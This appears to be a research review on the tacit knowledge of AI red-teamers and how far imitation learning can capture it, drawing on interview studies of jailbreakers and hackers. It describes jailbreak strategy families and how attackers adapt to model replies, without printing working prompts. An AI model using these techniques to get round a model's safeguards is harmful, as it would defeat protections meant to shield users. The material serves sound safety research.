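# The tacit knowledge of skilled red-teamers, and how much of it imitation learning captures

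## Red-teaming, tacit knowledge and learning by imitation

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with permission, to find its weaknesses so that its developer can fix them. The red-teamer may be a person or a program. The name comes from the US military, which by the 1960s used "red team" for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. Computer security adopted the term, and AI developers followed. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses a nearly identical working definition but warns that the field still lacks consensus on what the activity covers and how to assess it.

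Programs now do much of the attacking in red-teaming. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automation. Companies keep much of their testing private, so the true balance could differ. Skilled human red-teamers are one obvious source for programs to learn from. Whether that works depends on how much of what those people know survives in the records they leave.

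### From a goal to a report

Red-teaming begins with a goal, which can be loose or tight. In the 2026 review, some organisers told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single area of risk and divided it into subcategories. Organisers also decide how long testers have (from thirty minutes to two weeks), how many messages they may send, and what access they get. Most testers use an ordinary interface, though some experts receive a version of the model without its safeguards.

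The red-teamer then attacks the model, usually by writing text. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that people at that year's DEF CON hacker convention mostly used "AI red-teaming" to mean testing a model through prompts. The red-teamer writes a message, reads the reply, and decides whether to continue, change the approach or drop the idea.

A reply that looks bad still has to be confirmed as a failure. At the 2024 DEF CON exercise, the organisers counted something as a flaw if it significantly violated the model card, the document that describes how the model and its safeguards should behave. Testers had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce the bad output, and human judges assessed every report. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found no standard for disclosure. Organisers had published specific examples of harmful behaviour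 in only three of the six exercises examined, and a full set of 38,961 attacks in just one. This limits the public data available for training a model on red-teamers' work.

The *target* is the model or system under attack. A *query* is one message sent to the target. A *jailbreak* is an attack that gets the target to comply with a harmful request it should refuse. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them, such as a command hidden in a web page that the model reads for a user. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of tasks, on which an attack achieves its goal. A human or automated judge decides which replies count as successes.

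An attack's success rate can depend heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per task. An attack that works on one try in fifty has a success rate of 2% per attempt. If the attacker gets a hundred independent tries at each task, and a task counts as won if any try works, the rate per task is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such mismatches to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

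### What "skilled" should mean

Here, a skilled red-teamer is someone who repeatedly succeeds at new tasks under the same time and query limits as other attackers.

Repetition matters because models answer with some randomness and because many people attack them. If a thousand people each make one attempt with a one-in-200 chance of working, about five will succeed even if they are no more skilled than the rest. One famous attack is therefore weak evidence of skill. It shows that the target had a weakness, but not whether the person who found it could find another.

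The tasks have to be fresh because a high count can come from a narrow trick. Feffer and colleagues noted in 2024 that some testers working against the clock kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there. Such a tester could have a high total and still struggle with anything harder. Reputation has both problems, and it also depends on what people publish, which leaves out some of the methods company teams use. It is a reasonable basis for listing people to interview but a poor one for ranking them.

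The 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues supports the need for shared conditions. They took five real sets of instructions and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. They drew 100 attacks from each version and ran them against five target models, 22,500 attacks in all. The attacking model, search procedure and judge stayed the same, but success rates still varied with the instructions. Rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined harm. Both the vaguest and the most specific descriptions of the risk produced higher rates than those in between. The attackers were language models, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. But the same attacker scored differently depending on its instructions, so a success rate doesn't measure skill alone.

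### Knowing how, and being able to say how

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person shows in what they do but has not stated or cannot state. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) observed that we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot tell how we do it. Similarly, a cyclist who tips by an angle α at speed v must, to stay upright, steer towards the side of the tilt along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this formula, and people who have never heard of it ride well.

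Polanyi explained tacit knowledge in terms of attention. A skilled person attends *from* many clues *to* what they add up to, and is aware of the clues only while using them. A pianist who starts to concentrate on their fingers can seize up. Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, but could not identify which syllables those were. A red-teamer who senses from the wording of a refusal that the target is close to giving way might likewise be unable to identify which words gave that impression.

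Polanyi remarked that a cyclist may have no idea how they keep their balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still be able to ride. This is a problem for anyone planning to interview experts, because a skilled person can sincerely give a false explanation of how they do something, which even a careful interviewer may then faithfully record.

Two decades earlier, the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, had distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. A strong chess player might teach a weak opponent every rule and maxim that came to mind, and the opponent might memorize them all and still play badly, because knowing the maxims is not enough to see which one fits the position or how to apply it. Adding a rule about how to apply the rules does not help, since that rule needs applying too, and so on without end. Skill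 therefore has to show directly in what a person does.

Ryle thought it was always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, but that the explanation was not itself the skill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, most academic philosophers since Ryle have agreed that knowing how is distinct from knowing that. The opposing camp holds that knowing how to do something is knowing the right facts about it, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, credits a 2001 account by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson with starting the present debate. Red-teamers don't need to settle this debate. Even if skill consists of knowing facts, those facts would have to include when and how to use a technique, and someone could read a complete catalogue of attack techniques and still perform like Ryle's weak chess player.

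### The laser that would not work from the page

The best-known field study of tacit knowledge concerns the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced early in 1970. In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins conducted in-depth interviews at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one, often several times.

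Part of the trouble was deliberate, because laboratories saw each other as competitors. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always gives enough to show that you have done the thing but never enough for anyone else to do it.

But openness would not have solved the problem, because the experts did not know which details mattered. One told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how the lasers worked. One critical detail was the length of the lead from the capacitor to the top electrode. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made this lead too long, and the laser failed. Anyone who had seen a working model built a frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.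 Experts could also overstate how much a detail mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to do this could not overcome the difficulties, while another filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

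Two of the people Collins interviewed had tried to learn second-hand, from someone who had all the particulars but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed too. Collins warned that the case was probably unusually favourable to his argument, because the field was so new that scientists had picked up little of the relevant craft in their training. AI red-teaming is also new, so his warning weakens the comparison less than it would if red-teaming were an established field.

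Decades later Collins concluded that he had been running three different things together. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates them by what stands in the way of writing the knowledge down:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is merely unsaid. Someone is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. It can become explicit a piece at a time, and much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind.
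- **Somatic** tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle. The rider cannot describe it, but science in principle can.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living among its members. Collins sees no way to make it explicit from what we know now. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for instance, but the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable rests with the people who eat bread.

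The three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and they look alike from the outside because learning any of them requires spending time with someone who has it. The division is still useful for red-teaming. Bodily skill probably matters little to someone typing messages. Red-teamers may have plenty of knowledge they have never put into words, and good questions should bring some of it out. They also need collective knowledge whenever they have to judge what a particular public would find harmful. Collins drew up the scheme before large language models, which learn from the writing of whole communities. How much collective knowledge they absorb that way is an open question.

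There is a good objection to the laser example. Tacit knowledge has to be knowledge as well as tacit, and *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, doubts that the short wire counts as knowledge. Builders who copied a working design got a short wire without anyone knowing that its length mattered, so their success seems to come from the copying. This is a philosophical problem for Collins, but it is closer to good news for someone training a model, because a copier can do without understanding as long as the crucial detail is there to copy, as it is in a working laser but not in a circuit diagram.

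### Ways to get at the knowledge

One way to uncover tacit knowledge is cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what experts notice, decide and know. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, divide it into three phases: eliciting the knowledge, analysing it, and recording it in a form others can use. In the critical decision method, one of the methods in this family, an interviewer takes an expert through a single real episode several times, probing deeper each time. Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decision, in which experts recognise a situation and act without comparing options, grew out of interviews of this sort.

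The other route is imitation learning, which skips the explanation and trains a model to reproduce an expert's recorded behaviour. Training scores the model on how well it matches the record, whether or not the same behaviour would work against a new target.

Developers usually do imitation learning with a language model by fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a chosen set of examples. To imitate red-teamers, a developer collects their prompts and trains the model until it tends to write similar ones. The model's output also reflects its earlier training, so a good result may come partly from knowledge that the red-teamers never supplied.

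Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of an expert's examples. When an attempt succeeds, the model receives a reward and becomes more likely to do the same again. It can find methods that no expert has used, but the training depends on judging success correctly.

What a model can learn by imitation depends on what the record contains. The most minimal record is the final text of an attack, without the attempts, replies and thinking that led to it. Like the published laser article, it shows that someone succeeded, but a model trained only on such texts may learn what attacks look like and little about how to find one. The fullest is a process record, which includes every attempt and reply and, where available, the reason for each change. If Polanyi is right, even this record is limited, because the reasons experts give may not be the ones that guided them.

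The remaining questions are what strong red-teamers know that weaker ones do not, and which records of their work would let a model learn it.

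## What 28 people who attack language models said about their work

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, when formal teams for this work barely existed. The researchers began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each of them who else to talk to. The interviewees included staff at Microsoft and Google, several academics, an artist, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

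The researchers used grounded theory, a sociological method that builds a theory from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. They recorded 1,603 minutes of video, a little under an hour per interview. After the first interview, they realised that concrete examples would make the conversations much more productive, so they prioritised asking participants to share their screens and attack a model live while thinking aloud. They did this specifically to uncover tacit knowledge.

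They then analysed the transcripts in three stages. First they tagged passages freely, which produced 265 tags on more than 2,000 passages, and then they clustered the tags into 16 categories. Finally they chose the categories that best explained the activity and worked out how these fitted together. One of the three people who did the tagging had started out as an interviewee, so the analysis isn't fully independent of the people it describes.

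Inie and colleagues mostly use words instead of counts. "Most" means more than 14 people, "many" means 7 to 13 and "some" means 4 to 6. They wanted to map the ways people do this work, so a method used by only one person was as interesting to them as a common one. That is reasonable for a first study, but readers can't learn from the paper how common most of these habits were.

### Powders and potions

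The activity had no settled name at the time. Six participants called it prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others suggested scrying, alchemy and spellcasting. The researchers chose "LLM red teaming" (LLM means large language model) and gave it five characteristics. People who do it seek limits by trying to make a model do what its creators did not want. They work by hand and without malicious intent. It is a team effort, even among people who belong to no formal team, and it takes what the researchers call an alchemist mindset.

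Two of these characteristics partly reflect the study's design. The researchers chose to interview people who write prompts by hand, which partly explains "manual". They also concede that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. Neither characteristic is evidence that a program could not do the same work.

The alchemist mindset means working with a system you do not understand, mixing things together to see what happens without insisting on an explanation. One participant said the work felt like "hacking at something with a machete". Another objected to the word "toolbox" because people usually know what a tool does, whereas the available techniques were more like a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents. The same person thought talk of magic helped to keep people honest by discouraging them from believing their own hype about the models.

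Participants may have understood why their attacks worked without being able to put it into words, or they may have succeeded without understanding why. The interviews don't show which. The second is quite possible, since one of Collins's laser experts managed with four contradictory theories of his own machine.

Some participants worked methodically. One described a spreadsheet with 10 or 20 kinds of attack on one axis and attributes such as race, gender and age on the other, to show where a model was most likely to fail. Another kept a leaderboard of models. A third personally wrote the target model's hidden instructions, to be certain whether an attack had made it reveal something it shouldn't.

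### Choosing the next move

Inie and colleagues sorted what people did into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, which fall into five groups. Language strategies change the form of a request, for example by putting it into code or a different style. Rhetorical strategies use the kinds of persuasion and manipulation that work on people. "Possible worlds" strategies describe a setting where different rules apply, while fictionalizing strategies only borrow an existing genre or character. Stratagems exploit how models run, such as the randomness in their answers, or use the model itself to help.

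Like Ryle's chess maxims, the list of techniques leaves out when to use each one, so participants' comments about choosing between them matter more here than the techniques themselves.

They mostly described trial and error. One described falling into "a sort of a trance state" and spending an hour or two on something they had not really meant to try. Apart from the professionals, most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. They seldom planned it in advance. The researchers compare this to reflection-in-action, a term used by Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think. It means that a person tries something, sees the result, and revises their idea of the problem while still working on it.

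Two participants described steps that a finished prompt would not show. One would read a reply, look for each thing wrong with it, and work backwards to wording that might fix that fault. The other had learned when to give up on a line of attack. Once the model had put werewolves into a story, this person said, there was no getting back to the original aim, and the only remedy was to undo everything back to the point where the werewolves came in.

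Participants attributed some of these choices to intuition. One credited "snap judgments about what techniques will work". NVIDIA, where Derczynski works, later published *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, which describes how red-teamers act on such intuition. When they sense that a model is close to refusing, they back off or start a fresh conversation with a slightly different approach. When they sense that it is close to yielding, they keep pushing with small variations. According to the article, red-teamers build both "unconscious intuition" and conscious expertise from their successes and failures, and they pass on what they have learned to other red-teamers, though it is not obvious how they could share the unconscious part except by letting others watch.

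This sense that a model is weakening is the clearest candidate for tacit knowledge in the interviews and articles, but they contain no evidence that it is accurate. People who keep going because of it will probably remember the attempts that worked better than the ones that failed. Researchers could test it by asking red-teamers to predict the model's reply before they send each message, and comparing their predictions with those of beginners.

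If the sense is real, there is some reason to think a model could learn it. A red-teamer who works through a chat window sees the target's replies as text, so a full transcript should contain most of the cues, whether or not the red-teamer can name them. A collection of finished prompts lacks those cues because it leaves out the target's replies.

### Prompts expire and records go missing

The researchers described prompts as fragile. Developers kept updating the models, and during the study participants saw attacks stop working from one week to the next. One participant had noticed that classic prompt injection seemed to fail completely against Anthropic's model, and wondered whether the method had worked only from early to late 2022. Another called prompt injection a security hole that was "currently unfixable". Inie and colleagues found that specific techniques went out of date sooner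 than the broader strategies behind them. By the time they revised their paper, many of the techniques they had recorded no longer worked on the most popular models.

A model trained on old prompts would therefore learn largely from attacks that no longer work. The fact that attacks stop working also suggests that staying good at red-teaming for several years depends on the ability to find replacements.

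Much of that ability seems to have come from other people. One participant estimated that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active, and compared their exchanges to improvised comedy, with everyone playing on the same idea over and over. Another, who had written a widely read post of examples, stressed that most of them were other people's work. One professional said that their team had begun with an academic framework, but started over when the output was text instead of a number, and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. Collins's point that some knowledge belongs to a community seems to apply here. Individual skill is hard to isolate because a prompt that one person sends may contain several other people's discoveries.

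Most participants had no system for keeping track of their prompts and the replies, though many thought they should have one. One kept track of progress "internally in my brain" and in disorganized notes. Another had entries scattered between a notes app and discussion threads on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The community's shared record was mostly screenshots. Much of what these people knew may therefore be missing from the record because nobody saved it. That problem is easier to fix than the one Polanyi described, since software can log every message and reply without anyone having to explain anything.

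### What collected prompts leave out

Researchers can also study the prompts without interviewing the people who wrote them. For *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) collected 78 verified jailbreak prompts from a single website. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, then compared results and agreed on ten patterns in three types. "Pretending" prompts change the setting of the conversation but keep the same request, "attention shifting" prompts change both the setting and the task, and "privilege escalation" prompts are direct attempts to lift the restrictions. A prompt could belong to more than one type, and 76 of the 78 involved pretending.

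The result looks a lot like the classification from the interviews, and Inie and colleagues call the two comparable. Anyone who only wants a catalogue of techniques can get most of it from collected prompts, with much less work. Researchers can also measure how well prompts work. Liu and colleagues ran theirs against two models on 40 forbidden questions, five times each, a total of 31,200 queries. The later version of their study, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, tracked the prompts' performance over three months, directly examining the fragility that interviewees could only describe.

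But some of the skill isn't visible in a prompt. Several stratagems in the interview study, such as starting a new conversation or asking for another answer to the same message, don't change the prompt's text, so none of the ten patterns could cover them. A collection of verified prompts also leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how the writer got from one attempt to the next.

The prompts also don't include their writers' reasons. Liu and colleagues grouped their patterns by the "intention behind the prompts", but they inferred the intention from the wording and did not interview the writers. Two people could post nearly identical role-playing prompts, one after working out why the framing should succeed and the other after copying a prompt and changing a name. A model trained on both prompts could not tell which writer had worked out the reason.

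A much larger study of text is consistent with this. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo and Castro Fernandez, 2025) compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats across more than two million conversations. The jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex on measures such as variety of vocabulary and compressibility. We would expect this result if skill lies in choosing and timing attacks rather than writing elaborate ones, but also if most people who attempt jailbreaks have little skill. The comparison can't be used to tell which explanation is right because it did not separate experts from other users.

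### Were the experts any better?

Inie and colleagues interviewed people who were visible in the community, but did not measure how well they attacked models or compare them with beginners. If beginners would also describe trial and error, intuition and borrowed ideas, these habits are common to anyone who attacks models and don't explain who is good at it.

The target models were also easy to attack. One participant, asked whether any model could be provoked into misbehaving, could not recall a time when their team had failed. The knowledge that was enough against the models of 2022 may not be what red-teamers need against models that resist most attacks.

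Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did include beginners in *Don't Listen To Me*. They recruited 92 people and asked them to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They called the 46 who chose 5 or below "novices" and the other 46 "experts". Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, to help write a believable fake news story. Half of each group could use ChatGPT as an assistant. Human annotators scored GPT-3.5's replies by how detailed the forbidden content was.

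The experts got detailed answers more often than the novices, and their total scores across all attempts were generally higher. At the start, 39 of the 46 novices simply asked for the forbidden content, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and all of these direct requests failed. Novices still often succeeded, and their prompts were more varied. Experts tended to imitate well-known jailbreaks, even using the same keywords. Some novices came up with a pattern the researchers had not seen before, in which the request appears to protect someone, and everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer. Having an AI assistant made no statistically significant difference.

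This doesn't show that expertise hardly matters. Few of the "experts" rated themselves 8 or above, so the study provided little evidence about the very best. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and stop at any time, so a higher total may partly reflect persistence. They also had to put each query in a separate conversation, which ruled out most of the back-and-forth where Inie's participants seemed to use their judgement. The task was also too easy to separate good attackers from very good ones. When Yu and colleagues gave 766 of the failed attempts to a program that kept rewriting them, 729 worked within 100 interactions.

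One small episode in the study shows the gap between naming a technique and using it. In a survey afterwards, a participant suggested moving gradually from a harmless request to the forbidden one. The researchers tried this briefly, and the model refused halfway through. One of Inie's interviewees had reported success with the same general approach. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but Ryle would have expected this sort of result.

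The interview study's sample was also narrow by gender, with 24 men among the 28 participants. The researchers had approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and four agreed to take part. Some of the imbalance probably reflects who attacks language models. In a 2025 survey, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, women made up 26% of the people who had jailbroken a chatbot, against 42.2% of the full sample. But at that rate, about seven of the 28 participants would have been women, and only four were not men. The study set out to map the full range of what people do, and with such a narrow sample it probably missed some methods.

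### Red-teaming as a job

Most of Inie and colleagues' interviewees attacked models in their own time, for fun or out of curiosity. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming, two of them in pilot interviews. The group included managers, engineers and university researchers, and only two were women. More than half had under a year's experience, so the study is more about working conditions than mastery.

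Those conditions determine much of what gets tested. One participant's team at a social media company divided up a list of keywords and discussed little else. Another worked from a government list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. A third said that five days into testing, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Logs from such workplaces would be tidier than a hobbyist's screenshots, but a model trained on them would learn to imitate behavior shaped by assignments and office politics as well as by skill.

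One participant said that red-teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults related to that training, which makes them less creative. Experts in the 92-person study similarly relied on famous prompts, while novices explored more widely. Both findings suggest that experience can narrow a search as well as speed it up, and a model that imitates experienced people could learn to search narrowly too.

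Of the 15 people Ren and colleagues interviewed for their main study, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they found inaccurate or badly suited to their needs. One interviewee thought human experts would have to supply the first examples and principles in each new field, which developers could then use to train an automated red-teamer. This proposal is close to imitation learning, and it depends on experts being able to put the relevant knowledge into their examples.

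Red-teaming datasets may not preserve those things. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets, 15 of them PhD students. Twenty described red-teaming as a search through a huge space of possible prompts. Yet 19 of the 22 worked on single-turn attacks, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one reply. In that format, the attacker can't back off, press on or start again in response to the model's reply.

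Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recognised that watching people at work could reveal tacit knowledge that interviews miss. They chose interviews partly to learn people's reasons and partly because access was difficult. Companies often treat their red-teaming as confidential, and academics typically keep theirs private until they publish.

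## What 15 expert hackers recalled about where they looked

Software hacking is much older than attacks on language models, so software security is a natural place to look for expert attackers. Andrew Wilson interviewed 15 of them for a PhD, drawn from three communities: bug bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting flaws to companies; capture-the-flag players, who compete to break into systems built for the purpose; and security consultants. Wilson works for Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. Plushcap's *Bugcrowd Blog*, an index of the company's posts, lists Wilson as vice president for offensive AI.

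*Experience vs methodology* seems to be the only public account so far. Wilson published the post, which is about a thousand words long, on Bugcrowd's blog on 22 June 2026. Wilson planned to present the full findings two days later at the 18th International Conference on Naturalistic Decision Making, which covers research on how experienced people decide in real settings. The post explains how the interviews worked, but not how Wilson chose the experts or coded their answers. Bugcrowd also has a commercial stake in the results, since it sells access to hackers with varied backgrounds and Wilson argues that the findings support doing so.

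### Going over one hack four times

Wilson had worked with more than 200 hackers since 2012. When asked how they started a job, they kept saying they had used the application and "kind of knew where to look", but they struggled to explain how they knew.

The critical decision method is meant to get past answers like that. Each of the 15 experts chose a past job, and Wilson went over it with them in four passes:

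1. Build a timeline of what happened.
2. Add the circumstances, such as how far into the job the expert was, whether time was short and whether earlier attempts had hit dead ends.
3. Ask what drew the expert's attention, and how the surroundings and past experience influenced the decisions.
4. Ask the expert to imagine alternatives, including where someone less experienced would have got stuck and why.

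The method grew out of interviews with firefighters. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) heard each commander's whole story before asking any questions, which helped establish the interviewer as a listener rather than an interrogator. They then went back through the events in order and asked what the commander could see and know at each point. They did this partly to help commanders recall the context, since retelling an event from different points in time had helped eyewitnesses remember more accurately.

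A study of nurses provides good evidence that such interviews can recover knowledge experts have never put into words. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. When researchers asked them about specific cases, the nurses identified a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to build a training programme for new nurses.

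Much of the nurses' knowledge was what Collins calls relational, meaning that it was unsaid but could be drawn out with the right questions. The nurses' case also had an independent check, which Wilson's interviews mostly lack. Blood tests could confirm whether a baby was infected, so researchers could tell useful signs from imaginary ones. A successful hack confirms that the expert found a flaw, but not that the cue they remember led them to it.

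### Twelve of the 15 never mentioned a methodology

Security testers have plenty of written methodologies, including step-by-step guides and checklists. Yet 12 of the 15 experts never mentioned methodology as a factor in their decisions. The other three described it as scaffolding that helped them organise and report their work. They spoke fondly of how methodologies had helped them learn, but did not follow one step by step on the job.

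The experts did talk about their past. One former software engineer recognised a type of vulnerability because they had once written that kind of flawed code.

The interview may have encouraged such answers, because its third pass asked about past experience directly. Wilson does not say whether the interviews also asked about methodology, and if they didn't, the experts' silence about it means less. Klein and colleagues had guarded against this problem by first looking for evidence against the idea that experts act on recognition. They asked about rules and comparisons between options, and turned to other explanations only when the commander could describe neither.

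There is also good evidence that professional hackers do use checklists. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed 12 security professionals, mostly from Central Europe, about how they carry out different kinds of tests. Everyone who described testing web applications combined intuitive exploration with exhaustive checks against a list or standard. Testers who had automated the checklist often ran it alongside their own exploration. An expert who has to pick one memorable hack will probably not choose a flaw found with a checklist.

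The two studies are compatible if checklists cover the routine parts of the search and experience guides the rest. That would make an automated attacker easier to build, because its developers could write down the checklist and would only need to learn the rest from experts. But Wilson's result doesn't show how much checklists and experience each contribute to what testers find.

People can also be wrong about whether they follow a method. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* recounts Klein's first interview with a fire chief, who said he didn't make decisions and just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that it wasn't written down.

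### How recognition can replace choosing

Wilson designed the study around the recognition-primed decision model, which Klein and colleagues developed to explain how the firefighters made decisions. The model describes the following steps.

In the recognition-primed decision model, an expert first recognises the situation as a familiar type. This brings to mind which cues matter, which goals are realistic, what should happen next and what people normally do. If events go against those expectations, the expert looks again and may conclude that this is a different type of situation. If events fit, the expert imagines carrying out the usual action in this particular case, and does it if it seems likely to work. If the expert foresees a problem, they adjust the action, and if they can't easily fix it, they imagine the next most plausible one. They never compare several options side by side. The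 model's most important claim, according to Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, is that experience lets people come up with a plausible option first.

The original evidence came from 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. Klein and colleagues identified 156 points in their stories at which someone could have acted differently. At 127 of them, the commander recognised the situation and acted on that basis. Commanders compared options at fewer than 12% of these points. Many of those comparisons came from a fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. When people lacked relevant experience, they went back to weighing options, often in groups.

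The researchers found no case in which a commander followed a rule that a complete novice could safely have used. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is a sound rule, but the expertise lies in knowing when the roof is about to collapse. Ryle made a similar point about chess maxims.

In one case, a firefighter led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and very quiet. He did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues inferred that he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, which normally go together. If they were right, he acted on real information and gave a false account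 of it, as Polanyi's cyclist might.

A red-teamer might go through similar steps. Suppose a target refuses a request, and the red-teamer thinks it is reacting to the wording rather than the subject. They would then expect a rewording to produce a different reply. If the reply is the same, the guess was probably wrong, and they have to reconsider what kind of refusal this is. Unlike a fire commander, who has to imagine what an action will do, a red-teamer can often just send the message and find out. Imagining the reply should matter more when queries are limited, so experts may have their largest advantage over beginners then.

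Experts who defend computer systems also describe their work in these terms. Schaltegger, Ambuehl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Critical Role of Expert Intuition in Cyber Incident Response*, interviewed 23 people experienced in responding to cyberattacks. They formed a provisional story from a few clues, noticing when events matched a known type of attack or departed from what they expected. They then imagined possible responses and considered them one at a time. Under time pressure, they gathered just enough evidence to start containing the attack and left deeper analysis for later. They relied on intuition most when first sorting and analysing an incident, when uncertainty was greatest. But the researchers, like Wilson, started from naturalistic decision making, which makes it less surprising that they found its concepts in the answers.

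Klein and colleagues asked the commanders specifically about similar past cases and found only three decisions that drew on one. In one, a commander saw a billboard near a burning roof, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back. Otherwise, the commanders had seen so many fires that individual ones had merged into a general sense of what was typical. Wilson's examples from hackers are more specific, like the engineer's own flawed code. Hackers may work from particular memories, or the interview may have prompted them to find one that fitted.

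An expert who relies on one memorable case could describe it, and a developer could add it to the training data for imitation learning. A sense of what is typical, built up over hundreds of cases, is much harder to convey in a few transcripts. But a language model has already been trained on a great deal of code and many descriptions of security flaws, so it may start with some of the background that a human hacker needs years to acquire.

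### Chess patterns and deliberate practice

The idea that experts recognise good options comes from research on chess. In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often did not consider the best ones. He also described how strong players explore a promising move more and more deeply, much as Klein's commanders imagined an action before taking it.

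William Chase and Herbert Simon continued this work in 1973 with experiments on memory. They briefly showed players a chess position and asked them to reconstruct it. A master remembered far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but lost most of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon attributed the difference to the patterns masters have learned, which they estimated at 50,000 to 100,000. Kahneman and Klein note that strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn that many.

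A red-teamer who has learned patterns in how one model replies could similarly lose much of that advantage if a new model replies differently. Chess players can use a pattern for life because the rules stay the same, but red-teamers have had only a few years to learn theirs, on models that developers keep replacing.

Years of experience alone are not enough. The psychologist Anders Ericsson studied deliberate practice, which means working on specific weaknesses with tasks chosen for that purpose and using feedback to improve. Someone who has played casual chess for 20 years may have done very little of it. Ericsson and colleagues also point to motivation and to how well people monitor their own learning. Wilson recommends varied experience, including labs, competitions and building software. This could teach people many patterns, but Ericsson's work suggests that how they practise and whether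 they find out what they did wrong also matter.

Research on expert performance also sets a stricter standard for who counts as an expert. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that expertise leads to superior, reproducible performance, whereas Wilson's participants were "recognized experts", a judgement about reputation. Researchers in naturalistic decision making often rely on peer opinion because most professions have nothing like chess ratings. Capture-the-flag competitions produce scores on shared tasks, so a follow-up study could choose some of its experts by results and check whether the best performers describe their work differently.

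### When a red-teamer's intuition deserves trust

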